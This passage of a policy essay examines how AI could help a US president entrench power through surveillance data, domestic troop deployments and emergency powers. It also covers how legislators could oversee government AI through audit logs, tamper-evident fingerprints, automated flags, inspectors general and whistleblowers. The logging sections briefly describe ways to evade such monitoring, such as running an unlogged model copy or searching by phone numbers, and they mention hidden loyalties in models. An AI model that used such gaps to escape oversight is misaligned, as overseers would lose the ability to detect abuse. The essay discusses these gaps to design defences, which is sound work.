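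Federal agencies buy a lot of this data. The Department of Defense bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) recently bought access to the location records of hundreds of millions of people. In slides published by California's privacy agency, Bowman and Dwyer (2026) estimate that federal agencies spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year on these purchases. The estimate is rough because nobody keeps a full account. According to the Brennan Center, a working group commissioned by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that no one in the intelligence agencies knew exactly what data they had bought or how they used it.

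AI makes the same records far more revealing. A location record often carries a phone's identifier rather than a name, but the phone is probably at its owner's home overnight, and property records show who lives there. The other places it goes may reveal the owner's doctor, place of worship and friends. If several phones are at one address whenever a party branch meets, their owners are probably members. An analyst could work this out by hand, but at an hour per person, profiling a million people would take about 550 analysts a full year. AI could let a small team do the same work and keep every profile up to date.

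A leader planning to seize power could use such profiles to find protest organisers, or to see which officers had been meeting opposition politicians. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Sources aren't safe when surveillance is for sale* warns that purchased data can also expose journalists' sources. Many of the inferences would be wrong, but a leader who mainly wants to frighten people can tolerate mistakes. Trump's ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance would not prevent any of this if the purchases are lawful.

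### Section 702 after its deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The FISA Court, which meets in secret, approves the procedures once a year but not each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the stored messages for the American's name without a warrant.

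The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2025 figure was 34 per cent higher than 2024's 5,518, although the office of the director of national intelligence called the rise slight. The true numbers may be higher. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished FISA Court ruling that criticised agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The FBI says more than 99 per cent of its searches follow the rules, but auditing the search logs cannot detect searches that were never recorded.

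Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had voted 235–191 in April to renew it until 2029, with monthly reviews of FBI searches and criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Collection has continued under court orders issued before the deadline, which the Brennan Center calculates will remain valid until 17 March 2027.

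The administration wants Congress to renew the law before Democrats take control in January. Its officials say that delay would put lives at risk and that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. Some senior Democrats agree. Representative Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different" law if the new Congress writes it. Senator Mark Warner thinks renewal this year will have to be part of a larger bill. As of mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the NDAA.

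More than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, oppose adding it to any must-pass bill. Their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, says officials have misused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to ban data purchases. They argue AI has made both reforms more urgent.

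Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a warrant for these searches. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it has lawfully collected, just as the FBI doesn't need one to read a suspect's tax return. The FISA Court has accepted this view four times. In February 2025, a federal district court became the first to rule that the searches do need a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. That case is on appeal. One weakness of the tax comparison is that people send their returns to the government themselves, whereas Americans usually don't know when agencies collect their messages under Section 702.

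If Section 702 of FISA lapsed for good, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent. But a president might try to authorise the surveillance by executive order instead. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft such an order, "if necessary", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A president who issued one would be claiming the power without any of the limits Congress had attached to it.

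### What the surveillance bills would close

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would ban law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data, communications records and some other sensitive information, though they could still obtain it with a warrant, court order or subpoena. The House passed the bill in 2024 with support from both parties, according to *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, but it never became law. The SAFE Act (S. 3893) would also ban many such purchases, and would require a warrant for searches of Americans' Section 702 data. It would also narrow the range of companies that must assist with surveillance, which Congress widened in 2024.

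Support crosses party lines. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* calls for much the same reforms as the ACLU. Opponents of a purchase ban say the government should be able to buy what any company can, that China will go on buying the data anyway, and that police would lose useful evidence. The Brennan Center replies that companies cannot arrest, tax or deport anyone, that the Justice Department already restricts sales of sensitive data to China, and that police managed with warrants until recently. The first reply matters most for power seizures, because a leader could combine the data with control of the police. The Brennan Center also says opponents have produced no evidence that a ban would harm public safety, but the benefits of the purchases are hard to measure when agencies don't disclose what they buy.

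Banning agencies from buying data from brokers would probably do more against a power seizure than a warrant rule for Section 702, because brokers hold records on most of the population, including people who never contact anyone abroad. The warrant rule would protect the contents of messages, which brokers usually don't have. A leader who wanted to read an opponent's email would first have to persuade a judge. But judges could struggle to review applications properly if agencies used AI to draft thousands of plausible ones, so Congress might need to fund more court staff.

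The military AI bills would not close the loophole. Schiff's HALO Act would stop the Department of Defense from using AI to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections, according to MeriTalk, but buying the data doesn't currently violate them. Its ban on targeting people solely for exercising their rights would be easy to evade, because an official could cite a second reason, such as a suspected link to violence. Usefully, the bill's limits would apply when the department supported other federal agencies. Gillibrand's bill would restrict the department's use of AI for domestic surveillance. Neither bill would limit what the FBI or ICE did with its own systems.

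Even a complete purchase ban would leave the government with its own tax, benefit and immigration records. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data with one another, saying this would help find waste and fraud. The FBI can also open "assessments", preliminary inquiries that need no warrant. Cato cites a restricted government audit that found assessments of more than 1,000 news outlets, political office-holders and religious organisations. Local cameras are another source. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that about 120,000 cameras made by Flock now monitor American roads, although several cities voted in November to remove or restrict them.

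Congress could cover all these sources by regulating how agencies analyze data as well as how they collect it. A law might require a court order before any agency used AI to compile a profile of an American or map the membership of a lawful group, wherever the data came from. Tax and welfare agencies would need exceptions for routine fraud checks, and a leader would try to stretch them.

### Soldiers as police

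The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Offenders face up to two years in prison, but federal prosecutors, who work under the president, would have to bring the case. The Act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command.

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating back to 1807. It lets a president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. A president can also send them without a request when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or to suppress "domestic violence" that obstructs federal law. The Act doesn't define "domestic violence". Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, warned on a Lawfare podcast (2024) that a president could arguably invoke the Act over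 a protest that got out of control for three hours.

A president last used the Insurrection Act in 1992, during the Los Angeles riots. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 6* argues that custom and politics have restrained presidents more than law has. Custom may not hold in a disputed transfer of power. The Brennan Center notes that several of Trump's allies urged him to use the Act to impede the transition to Biden. In October 2026, Trump declined to rule out invoking it around the midterm elections (Mancini, 2026, *President Trump Not Ruling Out Invoking the Insurrection Act Around the Midterms*).

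### What the courts decided about the deployments

When Trump took command of 4,000 members of California's Guard in June 2025, he relied on a different statute. It applies when there is a rebellion or a danger of one, or when the president cannot enforce federal law with "the regular forces". A district judge blocked the order, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the deployment continue and said judges owed the president great deference. Another Ninth Circuit panel relied on that decision in a case about Portland. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that the Portland ruling rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

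That December, in a case from Illinois, the Supreme Court read "regular forces" to mean the professional military. A president who relies on this part of the statute must therefore show that soldiers may lawfully enforce the law in the situation at hand, and that even they could not manage it. Such situations are rare because the Posse Comitatus Act generally bars soldiers from enforcing the law.

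The Ninth Circuit applied this reading on 23 October 2026 and ruled 2–1 that the Los Angeles order had been unlawful. The majority also found that scattered violence during protests did not amount to a rebellion, as RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) explains. The majority refused to let the administration drop its appeal, partly because withdrawing would have let it avoid a binding precedent and make the same arguments again. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the court should have allowed the withdrawal.

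The decision came 16 months after the deployment began, when the troops had already left Los Angeles. Courts this slow cannot stop a seizure of power that takes one night. They can do more against entrenchment, because the precedent makes a similar deployment harder in nine states. But the ruling doesn't cover the Insurrection Act, and a president who can't use one statute has more reason to try another. In 1827, the Supreme Court left it to the president to judge whether an emergency justified calling out the militia. Braver (2026) argues in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* that a court deciding how far to defer under the Insurrection Act must examine how Congress developed it.

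Washington, D.C., has less protection because it has no governor and the president commands its National Guard. Trump sent troops there in August 2025 and has extended their mission to January 2029, when his term ends. Glenn reports in *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard's D.C. Deployment* that about 2,950 remained in early November. They are not allowed to make arrests, but new guidance lets them use battlefield vehicles, boats and up to 60 marked patrol cars. A district judge ruled the deployment unlawful in November 2025, but an appeals court suspended her order. The appeals court heard arguments in October 2026 and had not ruled by early November. If the courts uphold the deployment, a president will be able to keep a standing force near Congress.

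### Do these laws cover machines?

The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the use of "any part" of the armed forces to enforce the law, and a court could well decide that an army robot is part of the army. But in 1975, after the armed standoff at Wounded Knee, a federal judge in South Dakota held that the Act restricted soldiers' direct participation in law enforcement, not the use of military equipment. A related statute requires the defence secretary to prevent "direct participation by a member" of the armed services in searches and arrests, and a robot is not a member. Government lawyers could therefore argue that a military drone working for the police is only equipment, even if its software chooses whom to follow.

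The Insurrection Act, by contrast, is too broad. One clause lets the president use the militia, the armed forces or "any other means". That wording could cover autonomous systems from any agency, including systems that nobody imagined when Congress wrote it.

A government can get around the limits on soldiers more simply by using civilian agencies. The Posse Comitatus Act's ban on military policing does not apply to ICE, the FBI or Customs and Border Protection, which flew a surveillance drone over Minneapolis during the 2020 protests. If one of these agencies bought armed robots, the Fourth Amendment would still limit its use of force, but the ban would not apply.

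A president might also try to get around limits on troops by redesignating the land they operate on or claiming a different source of authority for them. Cushing and Masnick, in *posse comitatus*, describe how the Trump administration declared large areas along the Mexican border to be "national defense areas", where troops may detain people who enter. Mirasola (2023) found evidence that Trump relied on a claim of inherent constitutional power, rather than a statute, when he sent thousands of Guard members to protests in Washington in June 2020. Mirasola disputes such claims, but a statute that doesn't address them would leave a president free to make them again.

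### Rewriting the rules on force at home

McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (2026) calls on Congress to replace the scattered rules with one modern statute that has enforceable limits and court review. *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) proposes defining the president's power more precisely and adding checks. Protect Democracy's *How to reform domestic deployment authorities* (2024) focuses on loopholes in the rules for the National Guard. These proposals mainly concern troops. To cover AI, Congress would also need to define a deployment by what it does, such as patrolling, detaining people or closing a building, and apply the limits to every armed or autonomous system under federal control.

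Democrats and civil liberties groups have led the calls for reform. Defenders of wide presidential power say that troops can restore order when local authorities fail, and the administration cites a fall in crime in Washington. *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars* (Frudd, 2026) reports that homicides there fell by 26 per cent from a year earlier, but total violent crime rose by 12 per cent. These figures do not establish whether the Guard caused either change.

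A better argument for keeping some of this power comes from 1957, when President Eisenhower used it to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had used the state's National Guard to keep Black students out of a school. If the law had required the governor's consent, the governor could have kept defying the courts. A good reform would therefore let a president send troops over a state's objection, but would list the permitted reasons, set a short time limit and give courts access to the evidence. It could also forbid any deployment that stops a legislature, court or election office from doing its work.

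Such a law would make it harder to use a small protest as a pretext for automated policing. It would also give an operator, or a law-following AI, a rule clear enough to apply within minutes, which the current wording does not. But it could not physically stop a president whose machines obey illegal orders, and a president could still justify a deployment with false claims, as the Portland case shows.

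### Emergencies that Congress cannot easily end

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency but doesn't define what counts as one. A declaration unlocks special powers in more than 100 other statutes, some of which would be useful in a power seizure. The president can take control of radio stations or close them, call up as many as a million reservists, and, if the threat comes at least partly from abroad, freeze people's assets. With AI, a sanctions office that now investigates targets one by one could assemble thousands of cases against donors or campaign groups with alleged foreign links.

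Congress meant the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents. It originally let the two chambers end an emergency by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes invalidated that procedure, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, which does not require a vote. One that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

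The effect became clear in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him the money. Both chambers voted to end it, and he vetoed their resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required. A president who has declared an emergency can therefore keep it going with the support of 34 of the 100 senators, even if everyone else in Congress votes to end it.

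Automatic expiry would reverse this burden. Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which the Republican senator Mike Lee first introduced in 2019, an emergency would end after 30 days unless both chambers voted to continue it, and each annual renewal would need another vote. To keep an emergency in force, the president would need majorities in both chambers instead of a third of one. Members of both parties have supported the idea, partly because each party expects the other to hold the presidency at some point. Critics worry that a filibuster or a crowded schedule could cause an important emergency to lapse. They worry most about sanctions, because most sanctions depend on emergencies that last for years. Lee's bill largely exempts sanctions for this reason, but the exemption would leave the power to freeze assets open to abuse.

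The expiry of emergency powers would help most against a leader who tries to entrench their power after losing the legislature's support. It would do little if the leader's party controlled both chambers, and 30 days is a long time in a fast seizure. For powers over communications and the use of force at home, Congress could set a limit of two or three days, close to the 48 hours in South Korea's failed amendment. Congress would also have to stop a president from declaring the same emergency again the day after it lapsed. The Insurrection Act needs its own time limit because a president can invoke it without declaring a national emergency.

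## How can legislators find out what government AI is doing?

A time limit forces legislators to vote, but they can vote sensibly only if they know how the government has used its powers. They have often learned of secret abuses from people inside the government. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that came out because an employee or officer spoke up. AI systems will not speak up by default, because their designers will build them to keep the government's secrets. Officials may therefore prefer to give AI the work they most want to keep secret.

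### Why AI favours the executive

O'Keefe and colleagues hypothesize that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless new policies prevent it. One reason is that the executive has more uses for AI than a legislature, which mostly writes laws and asks questions. Executive agencies tax, police, spy and fight wars, and they hold the records that make AI useful for those jobs.

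The executive can also act as one body. A president can order every agency to adopt the same system, while the 535 members of Congress belong to rival parties and have to agree first. AI suits a unified organisation because data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are easier to control centrally than millions of skilled people. Officials who decide routine cases today may not know or care what the president would want, but an AI system at every desk could apply the president's preferences each time.

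Parts of the executive may get new models first. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives some agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

Some of this would be good for voters, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept, because a president could carry out more of the programme people voted for. AI could also help Congress. One staff member with a good model could search more government records in a day than a committee could once read in a year, provided the committee could get the records.

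### A search for forty legislators

Suppose a defence intelligence agency runs a classified AI system that looks for foreign influence on Americans. Two months before an election, a political appointee tells the system to map the contacts, travel and debts of 40 opposition legislators. The appointee calls this a counter-intelligence check.

For the public to hear about an improper request to a government AI system, the system has to record the request, something has to draw attention to the record, an auditor with a security clearance has to investigate, any witness has to be able to reach Congress, and a committee has to be willing to hold a hearing. If each step worked 80 per cent of the time, and the steps failed independently, all five would work about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one route works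 to about 55 per cent. In practice the steps would often fail together, because the same president influences most of them.

Forethought proposes that agencies keep complete logs of their AI use and that the law treat these logs as federal records. Agencies may not destroy federal records without approval from the National Archives, and deliberately doing so is a crime. But the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and the president can dismiss the head of the Archives, as Trump did in February 2025. If White House staff used the AI, a different law would cover the logs, and that law leaves presidents largely in charge of their own records while in office.

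The log has to be detailed, because an entry recording only that someone requested a network map would look harmless. An auditor would need the exact instruction, the name of the person who gave it, the model version, the databases the model opened and its output.

Tampering can be made visible by including in each log entry a short code, or fingerprint, that a computer calculates from the entry before it. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The agency could recalculate them all to hide the change, so an outside body would have to receive the newest fingerprint every few minutes. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, so it is hard to object to sharing it on grounds of secrecy.

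Fingerprints don't help if the AI's use was never logged. The appointee might use a second copy of the model with logging switched off, or a tool whose use the agency does not log, like the filter tools that the FISA Court criticised. Auditors could look for such gaps by comparing the log with the computing time the agency used, since running a large model takes a lot of computing.

### Who receives the warning

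Nobody can read millions of entries, so Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious behaviour automatically to an oversight body, ideally one like the FISA Court or a congressional committee. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the further research questions of whether government AI could send committees updates in real time or comply with subpoenas by itself. Someone would still have to build and test such systems in classified settings.

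False alarms would be the first problem. If the software sent 1,000 flags a day and each took half an hour to check, a committee would need more than 60 people working only on flags. It would be more manageable to use a short list of triggers, such as any search for a legislator, judge, candidate or journalist, and any attempt to switch off the log. The 40 names would then set off a flag immediately. If the appointee entered phone numbers instead of names, the software would need a list of legislators' numbers to recognise them, and that list would be a target for theft.

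Security officials would reasonably object to any automatic link between a classified system and another branch of government, because a foreign spy could try to exploit it. The flag could therefore be a one-way message in a fixed format that gives only the time, the system and the type of trigger. Auditors would read the rest at the agency, which would also avoid collecting every agency's secrets in one place.

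The flag could go to the FISA Court, whose judges have life tenure and are used to handling secrets. But judges usually decide requests and disputes that others bring to them, and they have no investigators. A committee can investigate, but its chair may be an ally of the president. It would be safest to send the flag to the committee's chair, its senior opposition member and the court at the same time, so that no single recipient could bury it.

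### Inspectors general after the dismissals

A flag is only a reason to investigate, because the appointee may have real evidence that a foreign government is bribing some of the 40 legislators. Someone with a security clearance has to find out, and that would normally be an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it and reports to both its head and Congress.

The 1978 Inspector General Act generally forbids agency officials to block an inspector general's investigation, but it lets the defence secretary stop one that involves intelligence or operational plans by deciding that national security requires it. Congress must then receive notice within 30 days. In the case of the 40 legislators, that notice might be the first Congress heard of the matter.

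Presidents can also remove the inspectors. The Act requires 30 days' notice to Congress before a dismissal, which can delay a removal but currently does little to reverse one. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the Act, but she refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She held that losing 30 days in the job was not the kind of irreparable harm that would justify reinstatement. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing.

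The offices have since produced fewer reports. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) counts dismissals in 11 of the 13 cabinet departments it covers. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, the departments' inspectors general issued on average 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. By May 2026 their staffs were 19 per cent smaller than in December 2024, and the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. These counts don't measure whether the reports got better or worse.

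Some of the new inspectors see the job differently. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, which relies heavily on unnamed staff, reports that the inspector general for veterans' affairs, who used to advise the secretary she now oversees, cut sections from a report and ended public alerts about urgent problems. She told NOTUS that her office remained independent and that the alerts had little effect. The acting inspector general for housing told staff that Congress had meant the office to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". An inspector with that view might pass a flag about the 40 legislators directly to the appointee's boss.

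An agency can withhold information even from an inspector general who is willing to investigate. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* reports that in March 2026 he told congressional committees that the department was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. He is an appointee from Trump's first term, so the dispute is hard to explain as partisan. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* reports that the administration's 2027 budget would cut 85 posts from his office and end its contracts for digital forensics, data analytics and cybersecurity testing, the skills an auditor would need to examine an AI system's logs.

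Congress can reject such cuts, but the Partnership for Public Service points out in *Weakening the watchdogs* that the administration can still shrink these offices through layoffs and unfilled vacancies, even when their budgets stay level. A law could set a minimum number of staff. It could also let dismissed inspectors stay in their posts until a court rules on their dismissal, although the executive would probably challenge that as a limit on the president's power to remove officials.

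### Auditors who work for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them, which makes the GAO much harder for a president to capture than an inspector general's office.

The GAO can't always get the records it needs. It can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The appointee's label for the search would put it in that category. Access is also a problem in less secret areas. A GAO employee told NOTUS that the office had dropped a few planned inquiries in 2025 because it didn't expect them to succeed, and some agencies refuse to answer inquiries that originate with Democratic members.

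Forethought wants Congress to increase the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security. Extra auditors would help little unless Congress also changed the law on access. It could give the GAO a right to inspect the logs of any AI system that processes data about Americans, however the president labels the programme. The intelligence agencies would object that this would expose their sources. Limiting the right to records of who was searched for and on whose authority would partly answer that objection and still reveal the 40 names.

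### The Pentagon's testing office

Auditors also need to know what a system can do. For weapons, much of that knowledge comes from the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. The Senate's defence bill would ask the director to check autonomous weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the director's office, saying some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

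GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes what followed. The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told the auditors they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and for about two months they lost access to test data because a support contract had stopped. The cuts also left staff with less of the secure workspace they need for classified programmes. GAO asks whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes, as no rule now does.

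The department can also buy weapons through a route meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees note that the testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects in February. Testing staff told the GAO they feared the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. New AI weapons are likely candidates for this route because their makers want to field and update them quickly.

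Congress has tried to protect the office's funding. It provided $336.1 million for fiscal year 2026, slightly less than the year before. The 2026 NDAA also required the department to request enough each year for the office to do its legal duties. The department's next request, in its *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), was for $112.4 million. Congress can still appropriate more, but the vague requirement to request "enough" left the judgement to the department that wanted the cuts. A fixed sum or number of testers would have been easier to enforce.

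The public can also see less of the results. By the end of July 2026, the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The members of Congress sent a letter asking for them to be restored.

### People who could still speak up

If the log is off and the auditors stay away, everything depends on someone who noticed. In the hypothetical search, that might be an engineer who saw the request or an analyst who received the finished map. With AI doing the work, there may be only two or three such people, and the appointee may have chosen them. (Employees of the AI company might notice as well, but they need different protections.)

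An intelligence employee can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general. The inspector general decides whether it is credible and passes it to the agency's head, who is supposed to send it to the intelligence committees. This process broke down in 2019, after an employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back on advice from the Justice Department. It reached the committees about three weeks late, and only because the inspector general had told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

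This route is weaker now. Many complaints arrive through hotlines, dozens of them hosted by the inspectors general's shared council. The White House budget office cut off the council's funding for fiscal year 2026, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, and some House Republicans want to abolish the council. MS NOW's *The ugly motivation behind the White House’s war against inspectors general* (2025) reports that Hegseth told senior officers the Pentagon's inspector general had been "weaponized" and announced an overhaul of military complaint channels. He argued that the existing system favoured "complainers, ideologues and poor performers".

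Forethought wants the law to let national security staff take their concerns directly to Congress. They could then bypass the inspector general and the agency head, the two points where the president has the most influence. Limiting who receives these reports to named, cleared staff on the intelligence committees would reduce the risk of leaks, which is the standard objection to direct access. Without a lawful way to reach Congress, a frustrated employee may go to a newspaper instead. The law should also protect employees who report a missing or altered log, since they may know that something is wrong without knowing what the log contained.

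### From a secret briefing to a public hearing

The House and Senate intelligence committees are meant to receive full information about intelligence activities. For covert operations, a president can limit the briefing to eight members of Congress: the two party leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each committee. They usually cannot bring an expert. Without one, a member who heard that an AI system was "screening for foreign influence" might not know to ask whose names it was screening.

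Committees also depend on records that the executive holds. The CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations in 2005. When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the interrogation programme, its staff had to read documents on computers in a CIA building. Some documents disappeared from the network after staff had seen them, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the system. The committee published a long summary that December, more than five years after the investigation began. Keeping a copy of an AI system's log in a building that Congress controls would prevent some of these problems, though the copy would need protection from foreign spies.

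A committee may have to keep what it learns secret. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned in court about it. But a chamber can still punish a member for disclosing secrets, and a member who misjudged the evidence could expose a legitimate operation. Presidents will cite that danger as a reason to tell the committees less.

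Agencies can publish statistics more safely than details of individual cases. The FBI already reports how often it searches for Americans' data under Section 702. Agencies could also report how many times their AI systems had searched for legislators, judges or journalists, without naming anyone. A jump from 3 to 43 just before an election would justify a hearing, and other officials would learn from it that something was happening before any legislator revealed a secret.

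The hardest objection to meet is that the president's allies may control oversight, because the majority decides which hearings take place. Giving the minority party its own right to information helps. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether they can sue to enforce a request. Congress could state in law that they can sue, and extend the right to cover AI logs. Both parties have a reason to agree to this before they know which of them will be in the minority.

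### Members who understand the answers

Congress once had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and produced about 750 studies. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, when its budget was about $22 million. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by restoring the funding. The GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, but auditing classified AI would add a lot to its work.

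Fellowships fill part of the gap. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year each. A term that short suits drafting a bill better than following a classified programme, since a fellow might spend much of the year waiting for a clearance.

Congress is also behind the executive in using AI. In September 2025, the House announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for up to 6,000 staff. Three months later, the Department of Defense opened its own AI platform to about three million people. The difference is due more to the sizes of the two organisations than to their enthusiasm for AI, which supports O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that the executive has more places to use it.

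How legislatures use AI tools matters more than how many they have. The University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* describes parliaments using AI to transcribe debates, help draft amendments, sort public submissions and manage schedules. These uses save time but don't help anyone check what a ministry's AI has done. The article also warns that legislatures in poorer countries may lack the money and expertise to oversee AI systems that their governments buy from abroad.

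To read an agency's logs, a legislature would need software that can search them inside a secure room. That software should come from a different supplier than the system under review, because a hidden loyalty in one company's models could otherwise affect both the system and the search. The legislature would also need staff with security clearances. In the United States, executive agencies carry out the background checks, so a committee that hired experts only after a scandal would depend on the administration to let them start work.

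## What can legislatures control through money, contracts and approval votes?

Congress has the most influence over a government AI system before an agency buys it, while the agency still needs money and the supplier still wants the contract. But Congress largely left the terms of military AI contracts to the Department of Defense and its suppliers. In 2026, this led to a dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over who may set limits on military AI.

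### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department cleared Anthropic for secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

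That autumn, the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted an any-lawful-use clause, which would let it use Claude for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI had made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

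On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department and written its case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

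### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government mainly argues that voters elect a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

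Commanders also need to know in advance what a system will do. The Justice Department told the court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone them if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

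Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei saying that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

The democratic argument is a good reason not to let a company decide, but it doesn't show that the president should decide alone. Members of Congress are also elected, and the Constitution gives them the power to make rules for the armed forces. Those rules matter more under an any-lawful-use clause, because the law is then the only limit on how the department uses AI. For example, the data broker loophole could allow the department to map an opposition party's membership with AI under such a clause. Only Congress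 can close that loophole with a rule that binds every supplier and every later president.

### Two laws and two verdicts

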